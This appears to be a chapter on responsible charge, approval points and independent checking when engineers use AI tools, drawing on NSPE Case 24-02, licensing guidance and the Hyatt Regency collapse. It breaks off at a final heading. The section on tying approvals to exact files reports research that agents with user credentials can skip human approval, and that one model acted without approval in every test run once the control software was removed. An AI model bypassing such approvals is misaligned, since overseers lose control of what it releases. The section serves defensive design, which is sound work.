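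### Engineer A's report and plans

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on the conduct of unnamed engineers. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) describes Case 24-02, in which the Board applied the concept of responsible charge to AI.

Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to prepare a report on a groundwater contaminant for a client, along with plans and specifications for modifying the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A was less confident as a writer and had relied on a mentor to review drafts, but the mentor had recently retired. So Engineer A gave the client's information to open-source AI software, which drafted the report after a few rounds of prompting. Engineer A also used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool, new to the market, to produce a preliminary design.

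Engineer A then checked the report much more thoroughly than the plans, comparing key facts with journal articles, searching the web for copied phrases and rewording a few passages. Engineer A gave the plans a cursory look and made some adjustments to suit the site. Engineer A sealed the report, although it was marked as a draft, and did not mention AI in either document. The client found the report satisfactory apart from small edits, but said it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

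The Board judged the use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. It accepted that Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly enough to keep it under their direction and control, much as they would have checked an intern's draft. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission, which the Board considered equivalent to making it public. Engineer A had also not cited the technical sources behind the report. Whether uploading information makes it public depends on where the software runs, since open-source software on a firm's own computers need not send data anywhere.

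The Board did not object to Engineer A using the tool for the plans. The breach was sealing its output without having been in responsible charge of it. The Board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and compared using AI to giving a problem to an intern. Engineer A had skipped the steps an engineer should take, which are to set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge and understand the recommendations, and accept the design only once it meets her own and the profession's standards.

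In the earlier Case 90-6, the Board allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design if the engineers, or others under their direction and control, had prepared them. In Case 98-3, it disapproved of an engineer who ordered a CD-ROM and began offering to design facilities despite having no experience in that field. Engineer A, by contrast, knew the field but was at fault for how they had supervised the tool.

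The verdict on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition, which the Board quotes. That definition excludes engineers who only review work after it is prepared, yet the report passed mostly because Engineer A reviewed it afterward. Perhaps Engineer A counted as involved from the start, having observed the site for over a year, gathered the material and guided the drafts. But Engineer A knew the site just as well when ordering the plans. The main difference was how thoroughly Engineer A checked the report and the plans, so the Board seems to have treated a thorough check as a large part of being in charge, at least for a written report.

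It also relied heavily on the errors in the plans to infer that the review had been poor. The same cursory review would have been just as much of a breach if the tool had happened to produce plans without errors, but probably nobody would have noticed.

The Board comes close to contradicting itself on whether Engineer A should have told the client about the AI. In its discussion, it says that AI fundamentally shaped both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the part of NSPE's code on giving credit for engineering work, which is worded as a duty. In its conclusion, it says that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose unless the contract required it, and that engineers should "consider" disclosing AI that plays a significant role. One could reconcile the two by saying that engineers owe credit only to people, since nobody credits drafting software, but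 then the duty to give credit would not be a reason to disclose AI.

The Board's view on confidentiality means engineers have to disclose some AI use anyway, because an engineer who needs permission to upload a client's data has to tell the client what she wants to upload it to. If a tool runs entirely inside the firm, whether she has to disclose it may depend on the contract.

### What licensing and professional bodies ask for

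NCEES adopted its Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shares the statement with the state's licensees for their awareness and notes that Idaho has not adopted it into law or rule. North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS, approved its more demanding *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* in July 2025. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) is much shorter.

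In 2024, NCARB's directors adopted a position on architects' use of AI, which Building Enclosure reproduces in *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*. The Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Rules* (2026) announces a binding rule that took effect on 8 June 2026.

| Text | What the signer should do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | Check AI outputs independently before use; document methods, data sources and assumptions; stay within their competence | Advisory |
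| North Carolina guidelines | Oversee all data inputs and the work in progress; be able to reproduce the output without AI; keep detailed records | Guidance on a binding state rule |
| ASCE Policy Statement 573 | Keep responsibility for the project; never let AI replace a licensed engineer's judgment | Advisory |
| NCARB statement of 2024 | Stay in responsible control and accountable for everything under their seal | Advisory |
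| Mississippi rule 4.5.2 | Not delegate critical decision-making to AI | Binding on the state's architects |
| NSPE Case 24-02 | Direct, challenge and understand AI output before sealing it | Advisory |

An engineer could agree with the ASCE statement and still not know what to do in practice. NCEES offers more practical guidance and also urges state boards to write their own specific guidelines or rules. The NCEES agenda for August 2026 listed dozens of motions, but none of their titles mentioned AI or responsible charge.

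North Carolina is unusual because its binding rule and its AI guidance are separate texts. Before May 2024, a licensee could be in responsible charge only of an employee's work, and the rule required duties such as client contact and financial control, as NC Construction News' *Law* explains. According to NCBELS (2024), the amended rule drops the word "employee" and requires the licensee to have full professional knowledge and control. The licensee must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, so an engineer who can't explain an AI-drafted calculation risks breaking the rule itself. It is less clear that the board could discipline someone merely for being unable to reproduce an output, because the guidelines quote no part of the rule that says so.

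Mississippi's rule has the force of law, but its scope is uncertain. The board's summary does not explain which decisions are critical or what counts as delegating one. An architect who lets an optimiser discard 390 of 400 column layouts has arguably delegated a critical decision, even if she chooses carefully among the remaining ten.

In 2024, the 150 licensing board members at NCARB's AI workshop disagreed about how regulators should engage with AI, but were close to agreeing that regulators should not limit useful technology and that judging individual tools is outside NCARB's role. NCARB planned to reassess whether responsible control suits AI, and to consider whether and when architects should declare their use of AI.

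It has since published a regulatory position and model provisions. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026) groups these with the NSPE opinion and guidance from other bodies, and finds that all of them share the concern that AI output needs qualified human review appropriate to the work. Together, these texts still do not give architects a nationally binding way to verify AI output. One of them, the American Institute of Architects' *Guidance for the Responsible Use of AI by Architecture and Design Firms* (2025), is advice to the institute's members.

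Model provisions are binding only in states that adopt them. Papers from the California Architects Board (2020) describe an earlier NCARB model law as an "aspirational goal" that state laws need not match. Adoption of AI provisions may take a while, and the three draft resolutions for 2026 in the board's *Board Meeting* (2026) papers concern other subjects.

### Can an engineer take charge of a design that AI has finished?

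Some engineers would say that no amount of checking makes an AI's design the signer's own. In ASCE (2026), an engineer named MacGregor describes getting a fantastic-looking result from a prompt and then asks, "Is it yours?" NSPE's definition allows a stricter version of the same worry:

1. An engineer may seal only work of which she was in responsible charge.
2. Responsible charge means taking part while the design develops, so reviewing it afterwards is not enough.
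3. When AI produces a complete design, the design develops inside the software, and the engineer takes no part.
4. All she can do with the result is review it.
5. She therefore may not seal it, however carefully she reviews it.

The first premise is secure because it is the ordinary rule on sealing. The second comes from an advisory statement, though binding rules partly support it. North Carolina requires authority to change or reject both work in progress and the final product, and Oregon treats reviewing designs as only one of the acts that show responsible charge.

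The third premise is the weak one, because a design starts to develop before anyone runs the software. For the transfer beam, the engineer can work out the column load herself, including the 150 kN of rooftop plant. She can also set the code edition and the architect's maximum depth, and rule out bar arrangements that would not fit at the supports. When the draft comes back, she can check whether the bending moment is close to 2,100 kNm, then raise the load and check whether the steel increases as it should. If it doesn't, she can reject the draft, change the constraints and run the tool again.

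An engineer who does all that has set the criteria, the method and the quality controls. She has also done more than review a finished product, so the fourth premise does not hold either. The Board's comparison with an intern supports this reply. *Reasonable Control* similarly argues that architects need not perform every task or understand a tool's inner workings, but should be able to test the output, recognise its limits and withhold approval.

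The same argument applies when someone else ran the tool. If a contractor emails an engineer a complete AI-generated beam design and asks her to seal it, checking every line and finding no error wouldn't meet NSPE's definition, because she had no part in developing the design. She would have to set her own criteria and work through the design again, using the contractor's version only as a suggestion.

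A harder case is the engineer who types a two-line prompt and gets back forty pages of calculations. Formally, she directed the work, but the model chose the load combinations, the support conditions and the method of analysis, and she may not realise these were choices. A graduate who wasn't sure whether a beam's ends were free to rotate would probably have asked her, whereas a model may assume an answer and carry on.

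North Carolina's requirement to be able to answer questions is a good test. A colleague can pick a few decisions from the forty pages and ask her why each one is right for this building. If her only answer is that the software chose it, she was not in charge of that decision and needs to make it herself before she seals anything.

*Reasonable Control* describes a failure of this kind, in which an LLM combines the adopted building code with another jurisdiction's amendment and cites a fire-resistance provision that does not exist in the adopted edition. The architect sees the LLM's conclusion and seals the document set without reading the provision. She was not in control of that decision, though she may well have been in control of most of the project.

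This reply does not answer Prevatt's longer-term concern. He thinks engineers develop judgment by staying with problems over years and seeing the consequences of their decisions, and that they will get less of this experience as firms divide work into tasks for software. An engineer who learned to size beams by hand can set good constraints and notice a suspicious bending moment. It is less clear that someone who has only ever supervised AI drafts could do the same. She would have less experience than her predecessor, but her signature would attest the same thing.

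### Reproducing the output without AI

North Carolina's guidelines say a licensee who uses AI must be able to reproduce the output "independently from any AI program". This requirement is reasonable for a code lookup or a simple beam, but much harder to apply to an optimiser.

Suppose the software searches 10,000 column and beam layouts for the apartment block and recommends the one that uses the least concrete. At half a day each, designing them all by hand would take more than twenty working years. Interpreting the guideline as a requirement to repeat the search by hand would in effect ban optimisers.

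The guidelines exclude only AI, though, which they do not define, and they do not say "by hand". If the 10,000 layouts are every combination of ten positions for each of two column lines, ten beam depths and ten slab thicknesses, an engineer could repeat the search with an ordinary script without AI. She couldn't do that if a trained model had generated the layouts as it went along, because without the model she would have no list of layouts to test.

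The recommendation contains three claims: that layout 6,214 is safe and complies with the code, that it needs a certain amount of concrete, and that none of the other 9,999 layouts needs less. The engineer can verify the safety claim without examining the search. She takes the loads from the drawings, follows them down to the foundations, and calculates the critical moments, shears and deflections with conventional software and some hand checks. That might take several days, but it takes no longer for a layout chosen from 10,000 than for one she sketched herself. She can check the amount of concrete by measuring it from the drawings.

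The claim that no other layout needs less concrete is harder to verify, but she can test it by sampling. If 1 percent of the layouts needed less, the chance of missing all of them in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. So if she recalculates 300 layouts and finds none better, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent are. That could still leave nearly a hundred better layouts. The client might then pay for more concrete than necessary, but the chosen layout would be no less safe.

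The most workable reading of the guideline is therefore that the engineer must be able to establish, without AI, that the chosen design is adequate. This reading fits fairly well with a later passage stating that the licensee should be able to understand and replicate the results and reproduce them "if necessary". NCEES similarly says that results should be verifiable and that licensees should perform independent checks, although how independent a check has to be is a separate question.

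The strict reading has a point, because it would stop engineers from using AI for work they could not otherwise do, probably including Heyne Tillett Steel's piled raft analysis. North Carolina already limits some of the risk of such use by telling licensees not to use AI on projects outside their established competence. An engineer who understands piled rafts but can't write code is within that limit, provided she has another way to check the loads on the piles.

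Reproducing an output can also be falsely reassuring. If the input file leaves out the rooftop plant, an engineer who repeats the whole search from that file will get layout 6,214 again, with the same column 150 kN short. To find the mistake, she would have to check the loads against the drawings.

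## Where approval points go and what makes them binding

An engineer can be in responsible charge of a transfer beam and still be unable to stop a contractor from building a different one. Her approval controls the work only if the contractor must get it before going ahead, and if it covers the version the contractor actually builds.

### Notification, review, approval and hold point

Construction documents use these four words loosely, but the words give the engineer very different powers. Suppose the fabricator wants to replace the bars in the transfer beam with a larger number of thinner ones.

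| Step | What the engineer does | If she does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Learns of the change | The fabricator goes ahead |
| Review | Comments on the change | The fabricator may go ahead at its own risk |
| Approval | Accepts, changes or rejects it | Nobody has authorised the change, but the fabricator could still cut the steel |
| Hold point | Releases the work or refuses to | Work stays stopped until someone records a release |

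The Iowa Department of Transportation's April 2008 specifications included a review of this kind. A contractor who ordered material or did work before the shop drawings were reviewed did so at its own risk. That rule puts the cost of wrong steel on the contractor, but it doesn't stop anyone from installing it. The specifications were stricter about replacing one steel section with another, which required the engineer's approval.

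The wording on stamps has also weakened. Troup (1999), in *Effective Contract and Shop Drawings for Structural Steel*, complained that insurers and lawyers were advising designers to limit their services, and that "reviewed for conformance to the design concept" had displaced "approve" on shop drawings. Under the American Institute of Architects' standard conditions, an architect's review does not approve safety precautions or construction methods (IRMI, *Design Professional Review of Submittals under the AIA Documents*). The AASHTO/NSBA Steel Bridge Collaboration's *Shop Detail Drawing Review/Approval Guidelines for Fabricated Structural Steel* (2020) uses both "review" and "approval" in its title.

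A contractor who sees a review stamp may believe that someone recalculated a connection when nobody did. An AI agent that treats a "reviewed" status as permission to release a drawing would make the same kind of mistake much faster. The most useful thing to know about any approval step is what happens if nobody responds.

### What an approval point must specify

A team needs to settle seven things in advance for each approval point. For the reinforcement shop drawings of the transfer beam, they might be:

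| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The fabricator submits the drawings, or anyone changes them afterwards |
| Object approved | Revision C of the drawings and bar schedule, with a list of departures from the sealed design |
| Role and competence | A named licensed engineer who understands how the beam carries its load |
| Evidence shown | The sealed drawings, the current calculation, the AI agent's comments and a list of sheets it could not read |
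| Permitted outcomes | Accept, accept with stated edits, or reject |
| Time allowed | Ten working days |
| If nobody answers | The drawings stay unreleased, and the request goes to a named deputy |

The evidence entry matters more when AI has prepared the material. As with the summary of the ground report, the engineer needs the original sources, in this case the drawings and the calculation. Even with these, she may still miss an error.

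"Approved subject to confirmation" is risky unless work stays stopped until the confirmation arrives. Otherwise the fabricator has an approval, and the condition is easy to forget.

Some construction contracts treat a reviewer's silence as consent after a fixed period. Contractors have good reason to want this, since a slow reviewer can leave a crew idle. This seems fine for a paint colour, but for the transfer beam it would let people pour concrete when nobody had done the check. A contract can instead keep the hold point closed and give the contractor more time and money when the engineer is late.

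### Approval points from design basis to restart

Each approval should come after there is enough to judge and before the next step makes a mistake expensive or dangerous. A large building with AI-assisted design might have eight such points:

| Approval point | What the named person approves | Before |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis | Loads, code editions, ground conditions and other assumptions | Anyone runs an analysis |
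| Tool selection | A particular AI tool and model version for stated tasks | Its first use on the project |
| Analysis model | The geometry, supports and loads in the model | Designers size members from it |
| Issue for construction | The complete drawings and the calculations behind them | The contractor builds from them |
| Fabrication drawings | The shop drawings and every departure from the design | The fabricator cuts steel |
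| Temporary works | The props and formwork, and the conditions for loading and removing them | Anyone loads or removes them |
| Site changes | The change and a new check of whatever it affects | Anyone builds it |
| Restart after a stop | The explanation of what went wrong and the remedy | People or software resume |

A small project can merge some of these approval points. On a house extension, one engineer can approve the design basis, the analysis model and the drawings together. But she would then first see a wrong load in the finished design, after the beam size, the drawings and perhaps the price had been based on it, and correcting it would mean redoing a lot of work. On the 12-storey block, the rooftop plant above the transfer slab would be reason enough to approve the loads separately.

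A firm can also approve an AI tool once for all its projects. This saves effort, but then nobody checks whether the tool suits each building. A tool tested on ordinary floor slabs may be a poor choice for a slab that carries columns, so a project engineer should at least confirm that the firm's approval covers the task.

Fabrication drawings need approval separate from the issue for construction, because the fabricator's departures from the design do not exist yet when the engineer issues it. Temporary works also need their own approval, because a slab that will be strong enough when finished may be too weak while it is half-cured and still on its props.

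Teams are most likely to leave out the approval point for restarting work. If a sensor detects movement in the props and the supervisor clears the area, the person who approves the crew's return should know why the reading changed, not just that the alarm has stopped. If the team stopped an AI agent for writing wrong entries into project records, the approver also needs a list of the entries it had already written, because fixing the agent does not correct them.

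Adding hold points doesn't always improve safety. A reviewer with thirty releases to sign in one morning will probably give a dangerous one no more attention than the rest.

### The hanger rods at the Hyatt Regency

The Kansas City walkways went through several approvals, but none included a check of the change that made the structure so weak. In the hotel's atrium, the second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. The engineers' drawings showed six steel rods running from the roof, through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second. At each level, the rods would have passed through box beams, each made of two steel channels welded together, with a nut and washer on the rod supporting the beam from below. Each fourth-floor nut would therefore have carried only its share of the fourth-floor walkway's load.

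The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, drew two sets of rods instead. One set ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beams. The other hung the second-floor beams from the fourth-floor beams, so the nuts under the fourth floor now held up both walkways.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) calculated the loads and tested copies of the connection. The code's safety factor was at least 1.67, so a connection with a design load of 90 kN should not have failed below about 151 kN.

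| Fourth-floor connection | Rods as designed | Rods as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Minimum strength expected under the code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Estimated average strength | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Strength as a share of the minimum | 60% | 27% |

The original connection was weaker than the code required, though the Bureau concluded that it could have carried the people there that evening. After the change, the walkways could barely support their own weight. When they fell, the most heavily loaded connection was carrying about 95 kN, a little over half its design load.

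Accounts differ on how the engineers accepted the change. The engineering firm WJE describes an approval by phone without any analysis or test. A teaching case, *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse Communication Case Study*, notes that the parties dispute the telephone calls. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, the engineers' project manager approved the change conditionally, and the engineers asked for a formal change request that the fabricator never submitted. None of these accounts describes anyone calculating the new load.

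The disciplinary findings are firmer. In *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld a finding of misconduct against Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. He had assured the architects that the double-rod connection was safe without doing the tests and calculations needed to determine whether it was.

The engineers had another chance when they received 42 shop drawings on 16 February 1979, which the teaching case records they returned with approval stamps ten days later. The walkway drawings carried the stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect. But *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) explains that neither Duncan nor Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, had reviewed the drawings that contained the change. A technician had checked sizes and materials, but the firm's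 own policy required more for a connection whose failure could bring down the structure. The court treated the breach of that policy as evidence of negligence.

The technician took reasonable care in checking the materials and, according to STRUCTURE magazine, questioned the strength of the steel in the rods. But the firm had asked for the wrong check from someone in the wrong role. The informal approval and the stamp probably also made each other seem less necessary, since anyone looking at one could assume the load had been checked as part of the other.

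There was also confusion about who had designed the connection. Duncan testified that he intended the fabricator, Havens, to design it. His preliminary sketches included some load information, but the final drawings omitted it, and Havens assumed the connection had already been designed. Havens had engineers who could have designed it, but the drawings contained no instruction to do so, and nobody did. The Bureau tried and failed to obtain the original structural calculations and any change orders for the walkways.

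Site inspection could not make up for this. The testing agency reported that it could not reach the bolted connections of the hanging walkways, but better access would probably not have helped much. The Bureau found that the finished structure generally matched the shop drawings, and that poor workmanship and materials played no significant role in starting the collapse. An inspector who compared the steel with the drawings could properly have released the work.

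Part of the atrium roof fell during construction in October 1979, which should have made everyone more suspicious of the structure below it. The disciplinary commission found that Gillum failed to review the atrium design even though the architect had specifically asked for a review, and that he misled the architect and the owner about it. Both engineers and their firm lost their licences.

An AI agent that compares shop drawings with contract drawings would very likely have flagged the extra rods, but Duncan already knew about them. The approval point needed a new calculation of the load on the nut under the fourth-floor beam, and a rule that Havens could not cut the rods until a competent engineer had accepted that calculation.

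### A material change voids the approval

As a general rule, a material change voids every approval that relied on what changed. The affected work then stops until someone competent approves the new version.

A change is *material* if it alters something the approver relied on, such as a load, a support, a material strength or the order of construction. This test is much easier to apply if the engineer lists those things in the approval. Without a list, someone has to work out later what the approver relied on, and that person often wants to keep building. Someone other than the person proposing the change should decide whether it is material.

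Another change on the Hyatt project illustrates the rule. On 4 April 1978, when the structural framing plans were five days old, the architects and city officials agreed to encase the walkways' steel in gypsum board so that it would last longer in a fire. The gypsum board made up about 13 percent of the weight of a typical span, but the National Bureau of Standards could not establish whether anyone revised the structural details to account for the change. The people in the meeting saw it as a decision about fire. A list of what the structural design relied on would have included the walkway's weight, and someone could have checked the change against that list.

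A reviewer's correction can also be a material change. In 2018, steel girders fractured at the Salesforce Transit Center in San Francisco, starting from cuts in their bottom flanges. ENR's *Shop Drawing Note May Be a Factor at Problem Transit Hub* reports that a reviewer had marked a shop drawing to point out a missing weld access hole, an opening that gives a welder room to work. It isn't clear from that report how much the note contributed. Still, a reviewer who adds a hole to a heavily loaded girder has changed the design, and somebody has to check the girder with the hole in it.

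A rule that voids approvals after a change has to be narrow, or people will hide small changes. If moving a pipe bracket stops the job for a week, nobody will report it. Under a narrow rule, changing a balcony rail voids the approval of whatever holds up the rail, but not the approval of the transfer slab. A change that affects nothing on any approver's list can go ahead with a note in the record.

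Updates to AI models need similar treatment. A new model version voids the approval of the tool, because the firm tested the old version, but it does not void an engineer's approval of a beam calculation that she checked on its merits. If she accepted part of a calculation only because the tool had done well in testing, and the update has exposed a fault in the old version, she needs to check that part again.

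### Approval points in English and Australian law

England requires two hold points for higher-risk buildings, which are mainly tall residential blocks. The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023 set out the procedure. At *Gateway 2*, the Building Safety Regulator decides whether to approve the design. At *Gateway 3*, it assesses the finished work and decides whether to issue the completion certificate that is required before residents can move in.

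The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building at Gateway 2, unless the applicant agrees to a longer period. If the regulator misses the deadline, the applicant can ask the government minister responsible to decide, but can't start work without approval. This protects the hold point, but it also means that late decisions delay construction, and in 2024 and 2025 many applicants waited far longer than 12 weeks.

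The regulations also govern what happens to the approved design between the two gateways. Their change control rules sort changes into three groups:

- For a major change, the client must apply to the regulator and wait for approval before anyone carries out the work.
- For a notifiable change, the client must tell the regulator first, and the work can then go ahead.
- For any other change, the project team keeps a record.

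The law therefore requires a hold point, a notification or only a record, depending on the size of the change. A change like the one to the Hyatt's rods would probably count as major in a higher-risk building, since it alters how the structure carries its load. The categories depend on what changes in the building, so an AI agent's edit to an approved drawing needs the same treatment as a person's. The team's change records go into the golden thread, the digital safety information that the law requires for higher-risk buildings.

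New South Wales relies more on the designer's declaration. Under its Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020, which covers apartment blocks and some other residential buildings, a registered design practitioner must declare that a *regulated design* complies with the Building Code of Australia. Regulated designs include those for the structure, fire safety and waterproofing. The builder needs the declared design before starting the work it covers, and needs a new declaration if the design changes. A certifier still helps approve the project. The state regulator does not have to approve each design first, but it audits projects and can order work to stop.

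The Australian approach avoids a queue at the regulator and ties each version of a design to a named person. Its weakness is that the designer makes the declaration, so if she has missed the rooftop plant, she will declare the beam compliant in good faith. England brings in a second organisation, which may catch the error, though an assessor reviewing a whole building has limited time for one column load. A project still needs its own approval points under either law.

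### Tying an approval to an exact file

A paper stamp is on the sheet it approves, a useful link that software can easily lose. In a document system, "approved" may be only a label next to a file name, and an agent could replace the file without changing the label.

Software can restore the connection with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. If someone changes the column load in a calculation from 900 to 1,050, the new file has a completely different fingerprint. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

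Suppose an AI agent has finished comparing the transfer beam's shop drawings with the sealed design and proposes to release them to the fabricator. A binding approval could work like this:

1. A separate control program receives the proposal. Only this program has the login that can release drawings.
2. The program suspends the release and takes fingerprints of the drawings, the calculation and the agent's comments.
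3. The engineer looks at those exact files and accepts, edits or rejects the drawings. The program records her decision with the fingerprints, her identity and the time.
4. Just before the release, the program fingerprints the drawings again. If they match the approved ones, it releases them. If they don't, it stops and sends the request back to her.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete version of this design. An ordinary log entry records that Alice approved something, but does not identify the file, the steps that led to it or the rules in force. The paper's system ties each approval to all of these and to the evidence the reviewer saw. If the reviewer edits the file, the system stores fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can go forward. Any later change invalidates the approval.

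The separate login in the first step is essential. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents can typically access the user's credentials, so an agent could skip the approval and act directly. In construction, the equivalent mistake would be to let the agent work under the engineer's account in the document system.

They also allow the system to reuse an old approval if the new case matches it exactly, but their results suggest caution. They replayed about 271,000 past decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance. For code, exact matches would have avoided only 0.9 percent of reviews. For writing suggestions, they would have avoided 72 percent, but about 38 percent of the reused decisions differed from what the person had decided. If a team reused one beam's approval for other beams with the same drawing, the match would also have to include the loads, because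 beams with identical drawings can carry different columns.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for electricity grid operators that uses approval tokens. When the language model proposes an action that needs approval, the software suspends it and issues a token for that user, session, tool and exact set of inputs. The operator has to confirm on screen, and typing agreement into the chat does not count. The token works once and expires after 300 seconds by default, so the action does not run if nobody confirms it.

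The safeguard worked in all 1,416 runs of a test with four language models, including attempts to reuse a token or claim authority the user did not have. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the control software, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request, which is negligible compared with the time an engineer needs to read a drawing.

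Nobody tested either system on construction work. Bindschaedler and colleagues used records of past decisions and some artificial workflows, not a live system. Mylonas and colleagues used a computer model of the Greek transmission grid, and the actions that needed approval were a simulation and two forecasting jobs, so a wrong approval could not have cut off anyone's electricity.

Both designs would need some changes for use in construction. Five minutes is too short for a submittal review, so the token would have to last for days and rely on the fingerprint to detect any changes made in that time. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out decisions that need several approvers, but the Hyatt shop drawings carried three organisations' stamps. Drawings often depend on other files, such as a shared building model, and the program has to fingerprint those too or it will miss changes in them. Saving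 a file again can also change its fingerprint without changing the beam, and a person then has to confirm that nothing material changed.

These controls alone would not have prevented the Hyatt walkway collapse. Software could have linked the engineers' approval to the exact drawing with two sets of rods and then released that drawing. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a valid record does not establish that the reviewer decided correctly. To affect the outcome, the software would have had to reject any approval submitted without a new connection calculation, and a competent engineer would still have had to read that calculation.

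The program also can't control a drawing once someone prints it. A site team can partly deal with this by printing a code on each sheet. At the hold point, the inspector scans the code to confirm that the sheet is still the approved version, then checks the steel against the drawing before releasing the pour.

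## When a second check is independent

A hold point can guarantee that a second engineer looks at the transfer slab before anyone pours concrete, but not that she will notice a mistake the designer missed. If both enter the same column load into the same program, they will get the same answer, so their agreement will be weak evidence that the slab is strong enough.

### People, organisation, method and tool

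A check can be independent of a design in four ways, each of which tends to catch different errors:

| What is independent | For the transfer slab | An error it might reveal | An error that could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | An engineer who took no part in the design | A slip the designer no longer notices | A misconception common in that office |
| Organisation | Another firm | A misconception common in the designer's office | A wrong figure in the brief that both firms received |
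| Method | A hand calculation instead of a second computer model | A modelling mistake | A load missing from both calculations |
| Tool | Different software, or a different AI model | A fault in the program or its data | A misunderstanding that both users share |

A client can confirm the first two from a list of names. Method and tool take more effort to confirm, but cases that engineers have reported to CROSS, a confidential safety reporting scheme, show why both matter.

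*What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a house whose walls did not line up from floor to floor, so a concrete transfer slab had to carry the upper ones. To save time, someone modelled the masonry walls as thin concrete walls, and the software treated them as stiff beams. A blockwork wall can't span like a beam. Building Engineer's *Cross Report* explains that a row of columns with hinged ends would have been a more realistic model. The builders put in less than half the reinforcement the slab needed, and it cracked. A second engineer rerunning the same model would have got the same wrong reinforcement, but a hand calculation with the wall's full weight on the slab would probably have exposed the problem.

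Software can also contain errors that its users did not cause. CROSS (2026) published a report from someone who found a steel section with wrong data in an analysis program's database. Engineers at two separate firms could both select that section and get the wrong strength, unless one looked it up in the steelmaker's tables. Bentley's *STAAD.Pro 22.01.00.39*, a list of faults in one release of its structural analysis program, includes an error in the deflection check for every design code. The error affected releases from 20.07.00.01 until Bentley fixed it in 22.03.00.28, so a designer and a checker could have used different releases and still been affected by it.

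### Check categories for British highway structures

The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges (DMRB), the British standard for motorways and trunk roads, requires more independent checks for riskier structures. Under the manual's *Technical approval of highway structures* (National Highways, 2025), the designer proposes one of four categories for a structure. A technical approval authority, acting for the body that runs the road, then accepts or changes it.

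| Category | Examples | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A single span under 5 metres | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
| 1 | A single span of 5 to 20 metres that is not heavily skewed | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
| 2 | Anything outside the other three categories | A separate team, which may be in the same organisation |
| 3 | A span over 50 metres, a movable bridge, post-tensioned concrete or a novel design | A separate organisation that the authority has agreed to |

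A newer version had replaced this one by April 2026, so some of the limits may have changed.

The checker must examine every aspect of the design and confirm that the drawings match the calculations. She must build her own analytical models, and she and the designer may not exchange calculation sheets, but they may compare results as they go. If the designer's bending moment for the transfer beam is 1,800 kNm and the checker's is 2,100 kNm, the difference should lead them to the 150 kN of rooftop plant that the designer left out. But a checker who knows the designer's answer may also keep adjusting her model until it matches.

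Even in a Category 3 check, the designer and checker work from the same Approval in Principle, which both sign and which records the agreed loads and other design criteria. If that document leaves out a load, two firms with separate models can both leave it out. The checker can report that the document needs to change, but only if she suspects that something is missing.

The authority is unlikely to find the omission in the calculations, because it does not review them even when a designer submits them. National Highways also says that the authority's agreement does not relieve the designer or checker of any responsibility.

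### The Institution's rule on shared AI models

The Institution of Structural Engineers has applied these categories to LLMs. Under its rule for Category 2 and 3 checks, the designer and checker must not use LLM tools that share an underlying model. The handover documents must record which LLM the designer used so that the checker can comply. Product names are not enough, since many companies' in-house tools are wrappers around a commercial model, and two tools with different names may run on the same one. Designers may still use an LLM to look for omissions in their own reasoning before they issue the work, but not as a substitute for the human checker.

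The Institution's position is stricter than the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges (DMRB). The Institution describes Category 2 and 3 checks as requiring independent tools, but the manual's checking clauses only make the checker responsible for the programs she uses and don't stop her from using the same program as the designer. The faulty steel section is a good argument for requiring independent tools.

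The guidance is undated, but it includes an answer that ChatGPT generated with GPT-4 in June 2025, so this version dates from then or later. Some of its reasons remain more valid than others.

The Institution advises keeping LLMs away from all calculations. One reason it gives is that they can't calculate reliably, and it supports this by quoting GPT-4's description of its own weaknesses, which would be poor evidence even if GPT-4 were still current. This advice is out of date because newer systems can write code or run an analysis program instead of predicting the digits of an answer.

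The Institution also says that LLMs lack the experience, judgment and grasp of context to recognise subtle but serious errors. This claim is harder to assess because the Institution gives no test results. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, and one might well catch an error that a tired engineer misses. But a firm that wanted to rely on an LLM as a checker would need to know how often it misses the kinds of error its own designers make. An LLM also can't hold a licence or be held responsible for the result, however good it becomes.

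The last reason is that a model used at both stages may miss the same errors in each. The Institution offers no data for this, but this reason is the most likely to remain valid as models improve.

A better model makes fewer errors, but a second copy of it will tend to make the same ones. Using another company's model for the second check reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because different models learn from much of the same public text.

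### How much a shared blind spot matters

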